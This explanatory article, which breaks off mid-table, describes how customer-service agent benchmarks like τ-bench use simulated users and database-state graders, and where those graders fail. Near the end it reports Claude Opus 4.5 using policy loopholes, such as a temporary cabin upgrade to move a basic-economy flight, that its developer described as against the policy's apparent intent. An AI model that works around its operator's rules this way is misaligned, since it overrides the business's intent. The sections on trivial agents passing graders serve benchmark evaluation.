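# Evaluating language-model agents that interact with simulated users

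## What these benchmarks measure and why the user is simulated

Benchmarks for customer-service agents test whether a language model can talk to someone who needs help, look up the relevant records, and change them within the rules of the business. In most of these tests, a second language model plays the customer from a script that the first model never sees. After the conversation, a program typically compares the records with what they should contain. Researchers have extended the method from shops and airlines to software engineering and clinical diagnosis, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

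*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one of the most widely used of these tests, is built around an online shop and an airline. In one shop task, reprinted in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a customer has received an order and wants to exchange two items from it: a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no keyboard that is clicky, backlit and full size, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat.

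The model that plays the clerk starts with none of this information. It has to ask which items the customer means and what to do if the right keyboard is out of stock, and then record the exchange in the database with the correct order, items and replacements. It also has to follow the shop's rules, one of which allows only one exchange per delivered order. If the clerk exchanges the thermostat on its own, it can no longer exchange the keyboard. Yao and colleagues saw GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, make this mistake when it exchanged the first of two items and then could not exchange the second.

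In this setting, an *agent* is a language model that talks to a user and acts through tools. A tool is a small program, such as one that returns the contents of an order. A *tool call* is the text the model writes to run a tool, and it contains the tool's name and input values. Many calls only read data. A call that changes a stored record, such as an exchange, a cancellation or a new delivery address, is a *write*. An agent can correct a wrong statement in its next message, but it may not be able to undo a write such as a cancellation.

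The *policy* is the set of written rules the agent must follow in a given business. It can require the agent to refuse a customer's request and find another way to help. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic-economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent should offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

The *user simulator* is the language model that plays the customer. In τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, its script contains the reason for the call, the facts the caller does and does not know, and instructions on behaviour. These can include telling the simulator to be mysterious and reveal little, an example that *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) cites. An *episode* is one test conversation, from the first request to the end.

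The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of four episodes on one task and in one of four on another, its pass@1 over the two tasks is 50%. In 2024 GPT-4o scored about 61% on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. This average doesn't measure whether an agent would succeed every time it attempted the same task, so Yao and colleagues devised a stricter measure, *pass^k*.

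### Why a recorded conversation is not enough

Older tests of dialogue systems used recorded conversations. For *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) had 1,249 crowd workers type 10,438 conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and four other subjects. Some played tourists, with a written goal that the interface revealed a little at a time. Others played clerks and searched a database through a web form. To test a system on these conversations, a researcher has it write the clerk's lines but takes the tourist's lines from the recording, regardless of what the system has just written.

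*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the problem with testing on recorded conversations. A tourist asks for an Indian restaurant. In the recording, the clerk asks about price, and the tourist replies, "Expensive would be great." The system under test asks about the part of town instead, which is just as sensible a question, but gets the same reply about price. The conversation no longer makes sense, and the system has to continue from a history that no real user would have produced. Cheng and colleagues call this a policy mismatch, where a "policy" is a speaker's way of choosing what to say next. When they replaced the recorded replies with those of a trained user simulator, the same system's success rate rose from 85.4% to 91.0%. The system that ranked first on recordings also did not rank first in live conversation.

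Part of that rise may have come from the simulator being an easy partner, since it was trained on the same dataset as the system. When Cheng and colleagues then trained both sides with task success as the reward, success climbed to nearly 98%. We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement reflects a fairer test and how much a more accommodating user. The argument against recordings holds either way, because what a user says next depends on what the agent has just said.

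The case for simulating the user is even stronger when the agent can change data, because a recorded "yes, go ahead" would authorise whatever the agent had last proposed, including the wrong refund. Giving the agent the whole request at the start doesn't avoid the problem either. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that the interaction is only meaningful if the two sides hold different information, since an assistant that had all of it could finish the task without speaking to the user.

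### What people cost, and what models cost

Human testers can react to what the agent says, and researchers still treat their judgement as the standard, but using them takes money and time. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between people and nine language models, on mathematics tutoring and document drafting. The conversations took more than twenty minutes on average, and the 107 workers were paid $20 an hour, for a total of about $10,000, or about $11 per conversation. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), 146 participants each spent two to three hours to produce a total of 2,124 conversations.

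Repeating a test with human users is perhaps the greater difficulty. A developer who has changed a prompt wants to rerun the test with the same users, but they are no longer available, and a new group will differ from the first. Dou and colleagues had 34 cases in which two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, and in 35% of them only one person reached the right answer. When people differ this much, a small change in an agent's score between rounds could easily be due to the change of users.

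Simulating the user removes most of the expense. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) reports that with GPT-4.1 in both roles, an average task cost $0.086 for the agent and $0.059 for the user. One attempt at each of the 279 tasks, which cover shop, airline and telephone support, cost about $40. A year earlier, Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per shop task for the agent, GPT-4o, and $0.23 for the user, GPT-4. Nearly 96% of that $0.38 went on text the model read, chiefly the policy and the tool descriptions.

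Running the same programme with people as the users would take roughly 160 to 190 hours per model and more than $3,000 in wages at $20 an hour. The simulator costs about $66. The estimate for people combines figures from two studies. Barres and colleagues ran each task four times, for a total of 1,116 conversations per model, and Seshadri and colleagues expected their participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four shop tasks. Dou and colleagues similarly estimated that their own simulators cost less than 3% of a human evaluation.

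Simulated users are less cheap when they speak. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses a commercial voice service as the caller and requires 1,875 four-to-five-minute conversations per model. That is well over 100 hours of talk, with separate charges for the caller, the agent and the models that grade the results.

### User simulators before τ-bench

Programs that simulate users are older than large language models. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) traces simulators built from data back to 1997. The early ones worked with *dialogue acts*, which are codes for what a speaker is doing, such as giving a price range or asking for an address. One simple model chose the user's next act based only on the system's last act. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) explains that this simulated user did not behave coherently because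 it ignored everything before that act.

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gives the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal lists what the user wants (a bar in the centre that serves beer) and what the user needs to find out (its name, address and telephone number). The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts still to perform, with the most urgent on top and a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn the simulator takes one or more acts off the top, and the system's reply can add new ones. For example, if the system answers a request for a beer bar with "Ok, a wine bar" and asks about the price range, the simulator adds the price to its agenda and places a correction above it. It then says that it wants beer, and gives the price a turn later.

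*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes this simulator's agenda method as a probabilistic framework and calls the common label "rule-based" a mistake. The label is understandable because in 2007 the researchers set the probabilities by hand, as they wanted to train a dialogue system before there was any data to learn from. After training on simulated conversations, the system talked to 40 real people and found a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues. This is good evidence that a crude simulated user can be useful for training, but weaker evidence about testing, where the simulator's behavior directly affects the score.

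*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) observes, however, that fully rule-based simulators take more labour and expertise to build as the tasks grow more complex. Simulators trained on recorded conversations, like the one Cheng and colleagues used, avoid hand-written rules but need annotated dialogues from the business in question, which a new business does not have.

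Prompted language models removed that requirement. In *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Davidson, Romeo and colleagues (2023) gave a general-purpose model two sample conversations and a new goal, and had it talk to existing dialogue systems without further training. With the best of the three models they compared, conversations reached the goal only 25% of the time, and it did especially poorly with complicated goals. Their argument about what a simulator should aim for has lasted longer than their results. They argued that it should match the success rate that real people reach with the same system, rather than get the highest rate it can, because no real customer gives the system information with perfect efficiency. To measure the human success rate, they had eight people hold 1,165 conversations.

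By June 2024 GPT-4 could play a customer from a paragraph of plain-English instructions, and Yao and colleagues used it this way in τ-bench. Because the model samples its words, the same instructions produce a different conversation on every run, unlike a recording. Agendas are still in use, and *ARGUS* (2026) proposes an agenda-driven framework for making user simulators more reliable.

### Three sources of a failed episode

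Language models act as both the agent and the user, and a program grades the conversation, so an episode can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

An episode can fail because the agent picks the wrong replacement, overlooks a rule, or forgets the second half of a request. The simulated user can also cause the failure, for example by asking for something that contradicts its script. Barres and colleagues class such a mistake as critical when it makes the task impossible to complete. The fault may also lie in the task or its grading. If a script does not specify which payment method the customer prefers, the simulator may choose one card in one run and another in the next. The grader accepts only one of the two resulting database states, so the agent in the other run receives a zero even though it did exactly as the customer asked. This category also includes errors in the tools'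 code.

Two studies of failed episodes divided the blame between the agent and the user differently. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed shop episodes with GPT-4o as the agent and attributed 4 to typing errors or ambiguities in the user's instructions and 36 to the agent. Seshadri and colleagues, also with GPT-4o as the agent, examined 45 failed episodes with simulated users and attributed 49% to the agent, 40% to the user, 2% to both and 9% to something else.

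These counts are less contradictory than they look. In one failure that Yao and colleagues describe, the simulated customer wanted a less bright lamp and preferred a particular power source. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer approved it without checking its features. Yao and colleagues blamed the agent, reasoning that real customers are careless too and a good agent has to cope with them. Another reader could fairly blame the customer. The samples also differ. Seshadri and colleagues used 18 tasks chosen to cover every level of difficulty, while the 40 failures came from a single run through all 115 shop tasks.

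## How a conversation runs when only the agent can act

τ-bench is a test with *single control*, which means that only the agent can use tools and the user can only talk. Yao and colleagues built each of its two businesses out of a database, a set of tools, a policy and a list of tasks. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Seven of the shop's fifteen tools can change a record, as can six of the airline's thirteen.

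Neither the agent nor the user can see the database directly. The agent looks up an order by calling a tool. The tools are short Python functions, and some enforce business rules. The shop's exchange tool, for example, returns an error if the replacement is out of stock or the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy, so an agent can break them without getting an error. The airline's cancellation tool will cancel a booking even when the policy forbids it, and the shop's exchange tool doesn't check that the customer has agreed to the exchange.

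Each task has a script for the user simulator and a list of the database writes a correct agent would make. Those writes turn the starting database into the *goal state*, the contents the database should have when the episode ends. Some tasks also list facts, such as a price, that the agent has to tell the customer.

The agent receives the policy, the descriptions of its tools, the results of its own calls and the user's messages, but not the script or the goal state. The simulator receives only its script and the conversation so far, without the tool calls or the policy. A simulated customer may therefore agree to exchange one item without knowing that this rules out exchanging a second. Yao and colleagues accept this, since real customers don't know a shop's internal rules.

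At each step the agent either sends the user a message or calls one tool. The episode ends when the simulator sends a fixed stop marker, and the agent can take at most 30 steps.

### Why the same task unfolds differently each time

In the published version of their paper, Yao and colleagues describe a task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of a decision-maker who sees only part of the situation. The hidden state has two parts, the database and the user, and a separate transition function determines how each part responds to the agent:

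```
database:   (s_db, a_db)      →  (s_db′, o_db)
user:       (s_user, a_user)  →  (s_user′, o_user)
```

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the agent's action, *s′* is the next state and *o* is what the agent gets back. For the database, *a* is a tool call and *o* is its result. This function is deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. No other customer buys the last keyboard during the conversation. The airline's policy also fixes the time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, so a rule about cancelling within 24 hours of booking has the same result on every run.

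For the user, *a* is the agent's message, *s* is the script plus the conversation so far, and *o* is the reply. This function is stochastic because a language model samples the reply word by word. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's word choice varies, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the user, so most of the variation starts with the user. A different reply then leads the agent to ask a different question, and the user's next reply depends on both.

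The failed exchange of the keyboard and thermostat shows how much the outcome can depend on the simulated user's wording. In Yao and colleagues' transcript, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges" but describes only the keyboard, and the agent exchanges it before he brings up the thermostat. If the simulator had described both items in one message, the agent might well have exchanged both in a single call. The agent is still at fault, since the policy tells it to collect all the items first and Yusuf had said there was more than one. But the same agent could pass this task on one run and fail it on the next.

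### The Mei Davis task

In another shop task, the script is for a customer called Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should mention the return and the exchanges together. If the shop can only do one or the other, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know the saving for both. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

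A correct conversation would go roughly as follows. Mei opens with both requests. The policy requires the agent to first identify her by email address or by name and zip code, so it asks for one or the other. She gives her name and her zip code, 80217. The agent uses these to look up her customer number, then uses that number to find her order. The record shows that the order has arrived and the bottle cost $54.04.

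The agent then retrieves the shop's full range of pet beds and office chairs. For each product it has to find the cheapest version in stock and subtract its price from what Mei paid. The two differences come to $41.64. (Yao and colleagues give this figure without a label, but as the other figure is the price of the bottle, it must be the saving from the exchanges.)

The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. A return changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and the exchange tool rejects any order whose status is not "delivered". So the agent has to explain that Mei must choose, and give her both figures. She chooses the return, which saves $12.40 more. The agent repeats the details, including where the refund will go, and asks her to confirm. When she says yes, it makes the only write of the episode, a call to the shop's return tool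 with three inputs: her order number (#W2890441), the bottle's number (2366567022) and the credit card that will receive the refund.

The agent tells Mei that the return is under way, and the simulator sends the stop marker. During the conversation, the agent can read records in any order and word its messages in any way. It fails if it makes the exchanges instead, or if it makes the right return without mentioning $41.64.

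Most of the script is there to rule out other endings. If Mei brought up the exchanges first and the return later, a careful agent could complete the exchanges and end in the wrong state, which is presumably why she has to mention them together. Her preference for the larger saving determines which of the two she picks. The script doesn't specify where the refund should go, but the policy allows only the original payment method or an existing gift card, so the outcome is unique as long as Mei has no gift card or doesn't ask to use it.

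### Writing a script with one correct outcome

Yao and colleagues drafted such scripts, ran them with GPT-4 Turbo as the agent, read the conversations and revised the wording, repeating these steps until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with the same model, for a total of over 4,600 conversations, and checked the tasks that it never or rarely completed.

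In Yusuf's task, a single clause in the script settles what the simulated user should do when the keyboard he wants, which has a multicoloured (RGB) backlight, is out of stock. The shop has two other full-size clicky keyboards, one with a white backlight for $244.91 and one with no backlight for $269.16. Without that clause, the simulator could choose either. In the version of the task described earlier, the instruction is to give up on the keyboard and exchange only the thermostat. In the version that Yao and colleagues print, the instruction is to take the keyboard with no backlight, and the grader accepts only that one.

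This makes the result easy to check, but it makes Yusuf an odd customer. Someone who wanted a coloured backlight would more likely take the white one, which is also cheaper. Few people contact a shop having already decided what they'll do if their first choice is out of stock. In *UserBench*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that the goals in tests of this kind, including τ-bench, are often overly long and unnatural.

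The need for a single outcome also limits which situations a test can include. In a real shop, two clerks might handle the same complaint differently and both be right. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that they excluded such cases from their benchmark of business tasks. τ-bench also simplifies some rules, such as allowing only one return or exchange per order, partly to make the tools and tasks easier to design. Yao and colleagues defend this tradeoff because careful work on each task lets a program replace slow and subjective human judgement. They would rather run a few good tasks many times than many doubtful ones once.

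The 40 trials also reveal some faults more easily than others. A script that made success impossible would stand out at once. If a script left the simulator to choose evenly between two outcomes, a perfect agent would still pass about half the time, and the task might just look difficult. Reading failed conversations catches some of these cases. Yao and colleagues found the four faulty scripts mentioned earlier this way and corrected them. They also acknowledge that using GPT-4 Turbo to tune the scripts may have introduced bias. Its questions exposed the ambiguities they fixed, and an agent that asks different questions may expose others.

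### What the user knows and when the user tells it

τ-bench's scripts mostly leave it to the simulator to decide when to mention something. They also leave it to improvise when the agent asks for something the script doesn't contain. Yusuf's script gives his name and zip code but no email address. When the agent asked for one, the simulator replied that he was not comfortable sharing it. In another transcript the customer's script contained the account name mei_kovacs_8020, and the simulator turned this into an email address that the shop had no record of. Both customers then gave their name and zip code, so no harm came of it, but an invented order number could have sent the agent to the wrong record.

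*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent such inventions by telling the simulator the limits of what it knows. The agent is a phone assistant with 34 tools for messages, reminders, settings and the like. The simulator's prompt contains a goal, a *knowledge boundary* and a sample conversation. In one task, the goal is to postpone the next reminder to 5 p.m. tomorrow. The knowledge boundary gives the reminder's text, which is about buying a navy bathing dress, and tells the simulator that it must not reveal this text and knows nothing else. The simulator can then recognise whether the agent has found the right reminder without giving the answer away. With only the goal in its prompt, the simulator made up a reminder about a doctor's appointment when the agent asked for more detail.

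Lu and colleagues read 1,032 conversations for each version of the prompt. When the prompt gave only the goal, the simulator invented information in 12.4% of conversations and failed to follow its instructions in 6.2%. Adding the knowledge boundary reduced these rates to 7.75% and 3.88%. Adding the sample conversation reduced them to 6.97% and 0.77%, nearly eliminating the failures to follow instructions but having little further effect on invention. The simulator also has one tool, which it should use to end the conversation when the agent has finished or after five failed attempts.

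Li and colleagues apply a stricter rule in their 2026 benchmark, Thinkingbox, which has 507 tasks in areas such as hotel bookings, car insurance and staff IT support. The user's first message is identical on every run. The simulator holds the remaining facts in a separate list and should release them only when the agent asks. In one task, a shop customer wants to upgrade her membership, and the list contains her name, her email address and her reason for upgrading. The simulator has to copy names, dates and numbers exactly, answer only the latest question, and say "I don't know" if it has no answer. It may not change its goal. The agent, not the user, decides when the conversation ends, but the user can send at most ten messages after the first.

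This rule leaves it to the agent to ask, and agents often did not. In 5,843 (39%) of the 15,000 conversations that Li and colleagues sampled from fifteen sets of runs, the user wrote nothing after the opening message. The sample included an attempt only if at least one of the fifteen sets had drawn a further reply from the user, so it was not tilted towards tasks that need no questions. An agent can sometimes find what it needs in the records, so not asking is not always a mistake. But if the agent never asks for a fact that the simulator releases only on request, that fact has no effect on the conversation.

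The rule also makes the simulated customer unusually disciplined. Li and colleagues note that their simulated user does not deliberately misremember details or become uncooperative. Real people also volunteer information. A caller may mention in passing that the hotel has already promised a refund, and the agent must decide whether that matters. A simulator that answers only what the agent asks tests whether the agent can draw out information, but not whether it can pick out the relevant details when a user offers too many.

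### Separating the decision to disclose from the reply

In τ-bench, ToolSandbox and Thinkingbox, one model holds everything the user knows, and only its instructions limit what it reveals. UserBench splits the user's job into two steps. The user wants help planning a trip and has preferences about things such as flights, hotels and restaurants, but at first gives only the outline of the trip. GPT-4o first sorts each message from the agent into one of four types. If the agent has asked a specific question about a preference the user holds, GPT-4o writes a reply that hints at that one preference. A user who wants a direct flight might say that they "prefer travel routes that minimize transit time". If the question is specific but the user has no such preference, or if it is too general, the reply is a fixed text saying so. If the message isn't about preferences, the conversation continues.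 After three messages in a row without a successful question, the user brings up one of the remaining preferences at random.

Qian and colleagues could therefore count how much each agent learned by asking. When agents could offer only one option for each part of the trip, Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most this way of the eleven models. Its questions drew out 26% of the preferences, and the user volunteered another 8%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, learned 11% by asking and 18% from what the user volunteered. Asking more did not guarantee a better plan, since GPT-4o chose better options than Claude despite learning fewer preferences.

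These are models from 2025, and their low percentages partly reflect the rules of the test. The instructions for sorting messages give "Do you have any preferences for the car?" as an example of a question that is too vague to deserve an answer, though most travellers would answer it. Each successful question also reveals only one preference. The largest trips in the test involve twelve, so an agent would need twelve questions and at least three searches before it could recommend anything, and it has at most twenty turns. The turn limit can't be the whole explanation, however, because Qian and colleagues found that allowing more turns did not consistently improve scores on trips with up to eight preferences.

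*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division in a test where a language model plays a doctor and conducts a psychiatric interview with a simulated patient who has a hidden clinical profile. One step identifies which item in the profile the doctor's question is about. A second step writes the patient's reply and receives only that item, described in everyday language, so it can't give away other symptoms. The drawback is that if the first step fails to match a sensible question to an item, the patient expresses uncertainty or reports that the symptom is absent.

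Even with the patient's disclosures this tightly controlled, the choice of simulator affected the length of the conversation. GPT-5.4, playing the doctor, needed an average of 15 patient replies to reach a diagnosis when GPT-5.6 Terra played the patient, and fewer than 11 when Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

### Several requests, and goals that change

A simulated user with more than one request also needs a rule about the order in which to raise them. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a simulator built from earlier conversations with real users. It raises the user's requests one at a time and adapts the original wording when the agent has led the conversation away from the original. It must express every request the original user had and may not add any. This is a reasonable way to keep the test faithful to the original conversation,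 but raising requests one at a time would not suit every business. In τ-bench's shop, the agent could not satisfy a customer who asked for one exchange, waited for it to go through and then asked for another. The agent could avoid this only by asking beforehand whether the customer wanted anything else, as the shop's policy requires.

In all these tests, the user's goal is normally settled before the conversation starts. Even in UserBench, which describes its users' goals as evolving, the preferences are fixed from the beginning and the agent gradually learns them. A τ-bench script can include a change of mind. The customer with the invented email address asks to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp, but under her script she should exchange only the lamp if the agent asks for confirmation. An agent that skips the confirmation will therefore also exchange the water bottle, which she would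 have kept.

Other benchmarks test how agents handle changing goals. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) uses the software of τ²-bench to run conversations in which the user's goal shifts partway through, in a set sequence. Such tests are difficult to design because each new goal needs its own correct answer. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) avoids this problem by using an existing problem with a known answer as the user's final request and constructing earlier, different requests that lead up to it. The original checking program can then grade the agent's last action, but an irreversible mistake in the middle, such as cancelling a booking the user later wants to keep, would need a separate check. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) lets designers independently vary what the user currently wants and the personality that determines how the user expresses it.

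### Incomplete requests in software engineering

Programmers also receive requests with details missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 reports of software faults that GPT-4o shortened, mostly by removing code and error messages. The agent received the short report and could ask questions of a simulated user, who answered from the full report. If the full report didn't contain the answer, the user said so. For comparison, each agent also worked from the short report with nobody to ask, and from the full report.

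When given an incomplete report and a user to question, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many faults as it did with the full report. The older DeepSeek-V2 fixed 59% as many. In both cases, the instructions required the agent to ask something. Without that requirement, the models mostly started work without asking anything.

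## How the outcome is graded

At the end of an episode, τ-bench's grading program checks two things and multiplies the results:

```
reward = r_action × r_output
```

The first factor, *r_action*, is 1 if the database is identical to the goal state and 0 otherwise. The second, *r_output*, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact that the task lists and 0 otherwise. The program checks for each fact by searching the agent's messages to the customer for an exact string, such as "41.64" in the Mei Davis task. If a task lists no facts, *r_output* is 1.

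There is no partial credit, so an agent that passes only one of the two checks gets 0.

### One final state, many conversations

This formula doesn't depend on how the agent reached the result, so many different conversations can earn full marks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checked this on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench by making harmless additions to each task's reference solution, such as an extra call that only reads data. The grader accepted all of them.

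Writes affect the outcome much more than reads do. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared attempts at τ-bench tasks with successful attempts at the same tasks and counted the extra or missing reads and writes in each. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the airline agent, each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 96%, and each extra or missing read cut them by 19%. With GPT-5, reads made no statistically significant difference. Part of this pattern follows from the grading rule, since an extra write usually alters the database and an extra read never does.

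Comparing the whole database also catches changes that nobody asked for. If the agent returns the bottle but also overwrites Mei's address, the database no longer matches the goal state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that graders check irrelevant data as well as relevant data. The paper points out that OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, checks only the data that the task concerns, so an agent could do extra damage and still pass.

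### Other kinds of check

Barres and colleagues kept both of these checks in τ²-bench and added three more. A *status assertion* is a small function that tests one condition at the end of the episode, such as whether the caller's phone has a connection. *Action matching* searches the episode for every step of the reference solution. A *natural-language assertion* is a sentence about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", and a language model judges whether it is true. Each task uses only some of the five checks, and the telephone-support tasks use only status assertions.

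Status assertions suit a repair, because the caller may change several settings along the way and all that matters is that the phone works. But an assertion checks only the condition it specifies. If the agent gets the phone connected and also changes the caller's plan, the episode passes unless another assertion covers the plan. Action matching can require a step that doesn't change the data, such as looking up a booking before cancelling it, but it penalises an agent that gets the same information another way.

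A natural-language assertion could cover almost any rule, but it is only as reliable as the model that judges it. According to Zhang and colleagues, no τ²-bench task counts these assertions towards its reward. Their audit of another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, supports leaving them out. MCP-Atlas uses a single model to judge the answers to all 500 tasks against lists of factual claims. When they gave the judge identical input twice at temperature zero, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

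A grader with more than two checks can multiply them all in the same way:

```
reward = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
```

Each *c* is 1 if the episode passes that check and 0 otherwise. An agent that pays the right refund but breaks a rule covered by one of the checks scores 0. Adding checks can therefore catch more kinds of unwanted side effects, but it also gives the grader more chances to fail a correct episode by mistake. If each of ten checks wrongly failed 2% of correct episodes, independently of the others, the product would be 0 for about 18% of them.

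### Breaches that leave no trace

Suppose the agent processes Mei's return as soon as she says she prefers it, without getting the confirmation that the shop's policy requires. The reward is still 1, because the database ends up as it should and the agent has already given her both figures. No record shows that Mei never had the chance to object to where the refund was going.

A task writer can sometimes script the simulated user so that such a breach changes the final database. In one τ-bench task, the customer drops her water-bottle exchange when asked to confirm it, so an agent that doesn't ask ends with the wrong database.

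Another method is to require the agent to record the required step in the database. In one banking task that Zhang and colleagues describe, Yuki Nakamura asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her card's annual fee, and the agent has to verify her identity and log the verification. Zhang and colleagues took a successful episode and removed only the logging call and its result. Yuki still gave her date of birth and address when the agent asked, and her application for a new card was still in the database, but the grader failed the episode because the verification record was missing. This method catches an agent that skips the step, but an agent that logged a verification without asking Yuki anything would presumably pass.

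If breaking a rule leaves no record, checking for violations requires reading the conversation. A language model can do this cheaply, but it sometimes misses forbidden writes. Human readers also sometimes disagree with the automatic reward.

### Full marks for doing nothing

Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel a flight and refund the ticket. The ticket is non-refundable, so the agent should look up the booking, check the rules and refuse. A refusal doesn't change the database, so the goal state is the same as the starting state. The task of this kind that Zhu and colleagues describe also doesn't require the agent to state any facts. Both factors of the reward are therefore 1 from the start, and an agent that never replies gets the full reward.

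Zhu and colleagues measured this gap with two trivial agents. The first did nothing and passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks (7 of 115). GPT-4o had passed only 35% of the airline tasks. The second agent output the entire database. It passed the same tasks, plus a few that also required leaving the database unchanged but required the agent to state a fact, because that fact appeared somewhere in the output. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. Both agents succeed or fail on the same tasks every time, so repeating the test doesn't lower their scores.

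Zhu and colleagues say the results overestimate performance by 38% and 40%. That is probably too strong a claim about real agents, which have to deal with a customer who wants the refund and may press for it. Unlike the do-nothing agent, GPT-4o could fail these tasks by giving in. The results do show that one can conclude little from a pass on such a task, because the agent may have explained the rule correctly, misunderstood the request, or stopped replying.

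Adding a required fact to the check helps only if the matching string is hard to produce by accident. A search for "refundable" succeeds on both "your ticket is not refundable" and the false statement "your ticket is refundable". Zhu and colleagues marked τ-bench down for not specifying how it handles negation.

Zhang and colleagues later tested the graders of the 146 τ²-bench tasks more systematically. For each task, they ran the reference solution, an empty episode, the harmless variants described earlier, and *near-misses*, in which one step was missing or one input was slightly wrong. On 89 tasks, the grader judged all of these correctly. On 33 tasks, it rejected the empty episode but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only 53% of a task's near-misses.

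On the remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline set, the reference solution writes nothing to the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. One of the 24 also requires the agent to state some information. On the other 23, nearly half of the 50 airline tasks, an agent that does nothing gets the same full marks as one that handles the task correctly.

A task author can avoid this problem by combining a request the agent must refuse with one it must carry out. In another airline task from the same study, Mia Kim wants a passenger removed from a booking, which the policy forbids. She also wants the cheapest direct round trip from New York to the West Coast. The agent passes only if the old booking is unchanged and the new one exists, so an agent that does nothing fails.

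### Correct solutions marked wrong

The opposite error occurs when the goal state is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every τ-bench task by hand and found reference solutions that broke the benchmark's policy. One shop solution exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy only allows exchanges for a different version of the product. One airline solution issued a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and the customer wanted neither. On both tasks, an agent that followed the policy would have scored 0.

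Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues had earlier given τ-bench full credit for the correctness of its solutions because its paper described how the designers had checked them by hand. A task-by-task audit is much better evidence than such a description, and it shows that the designers missed many errors.

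Some reference solutions were correct but too narrow. In one airline task, the policy and the request allowed booking either no checked bags or three free ones, but the grader accepted only the first. Cuadron and colleagues also judged that 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 shop scripts lacked details that could decide the outcome, such as which of two credit cards the customer wanted to use.

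In other cases, the grade depends on how the policy is interpreted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes a case in which a distressed airline customer wanted to move a basic-economy flight by two days. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic-economy flights, so refusal was the benchmark's expected outcome. But the policy lets any passenger change cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change their flights. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the customer could pay to upgrade and then move the flight. The resulting database differed from the goal state, so the benchmark counted the attempt as a failure.

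Anthropic called this solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in the launch announcement. But in the model's system card, a longer technical report, it described the same behaviour as exploiting a loophole against the policy's apparent intent, and added that the model sometimes moved the passenger back to the cheaper cabin afterwards. A second loophole was to cancel a basic-economy booking and make a new one on the desired date. The model stopped using these methods when Anthropic added a sentence to the policy stating that it was meant to rule out every way of making a change.

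Whether the benchmark was wrong to give 0 therefore depends on what the airline intended, which its written policy didn't make clear. An airline might well accept the upgrade, since the customer pays the difference in fare, but upgrading a passenger for a few minutes and then reversing it would be harder to defend. Cancelling and rebooking is also the expected solution in the airline task described at the start, where the customer had booked less than 24 hours earlier and the policy allowed the cancellation. The final state can show that an agent did something unexpected, but someone still has to decide whether the business would have permitted it.

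### Corrected task sets

Cuadron and colleagues released a revision, τ-bench Verified, that corrects reference solutions, adds missing details to the scripts, and accepts several outcomes for some tasks. Anthropic separately corrected the airline tasks of τ²-bench, including how they handle the two loopholes, and sent its changes to the benchmark's maintainers. The table gives the success rates of six models before and after these corrections.

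| Model | Corrections by | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | Cuadron and colleagues | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
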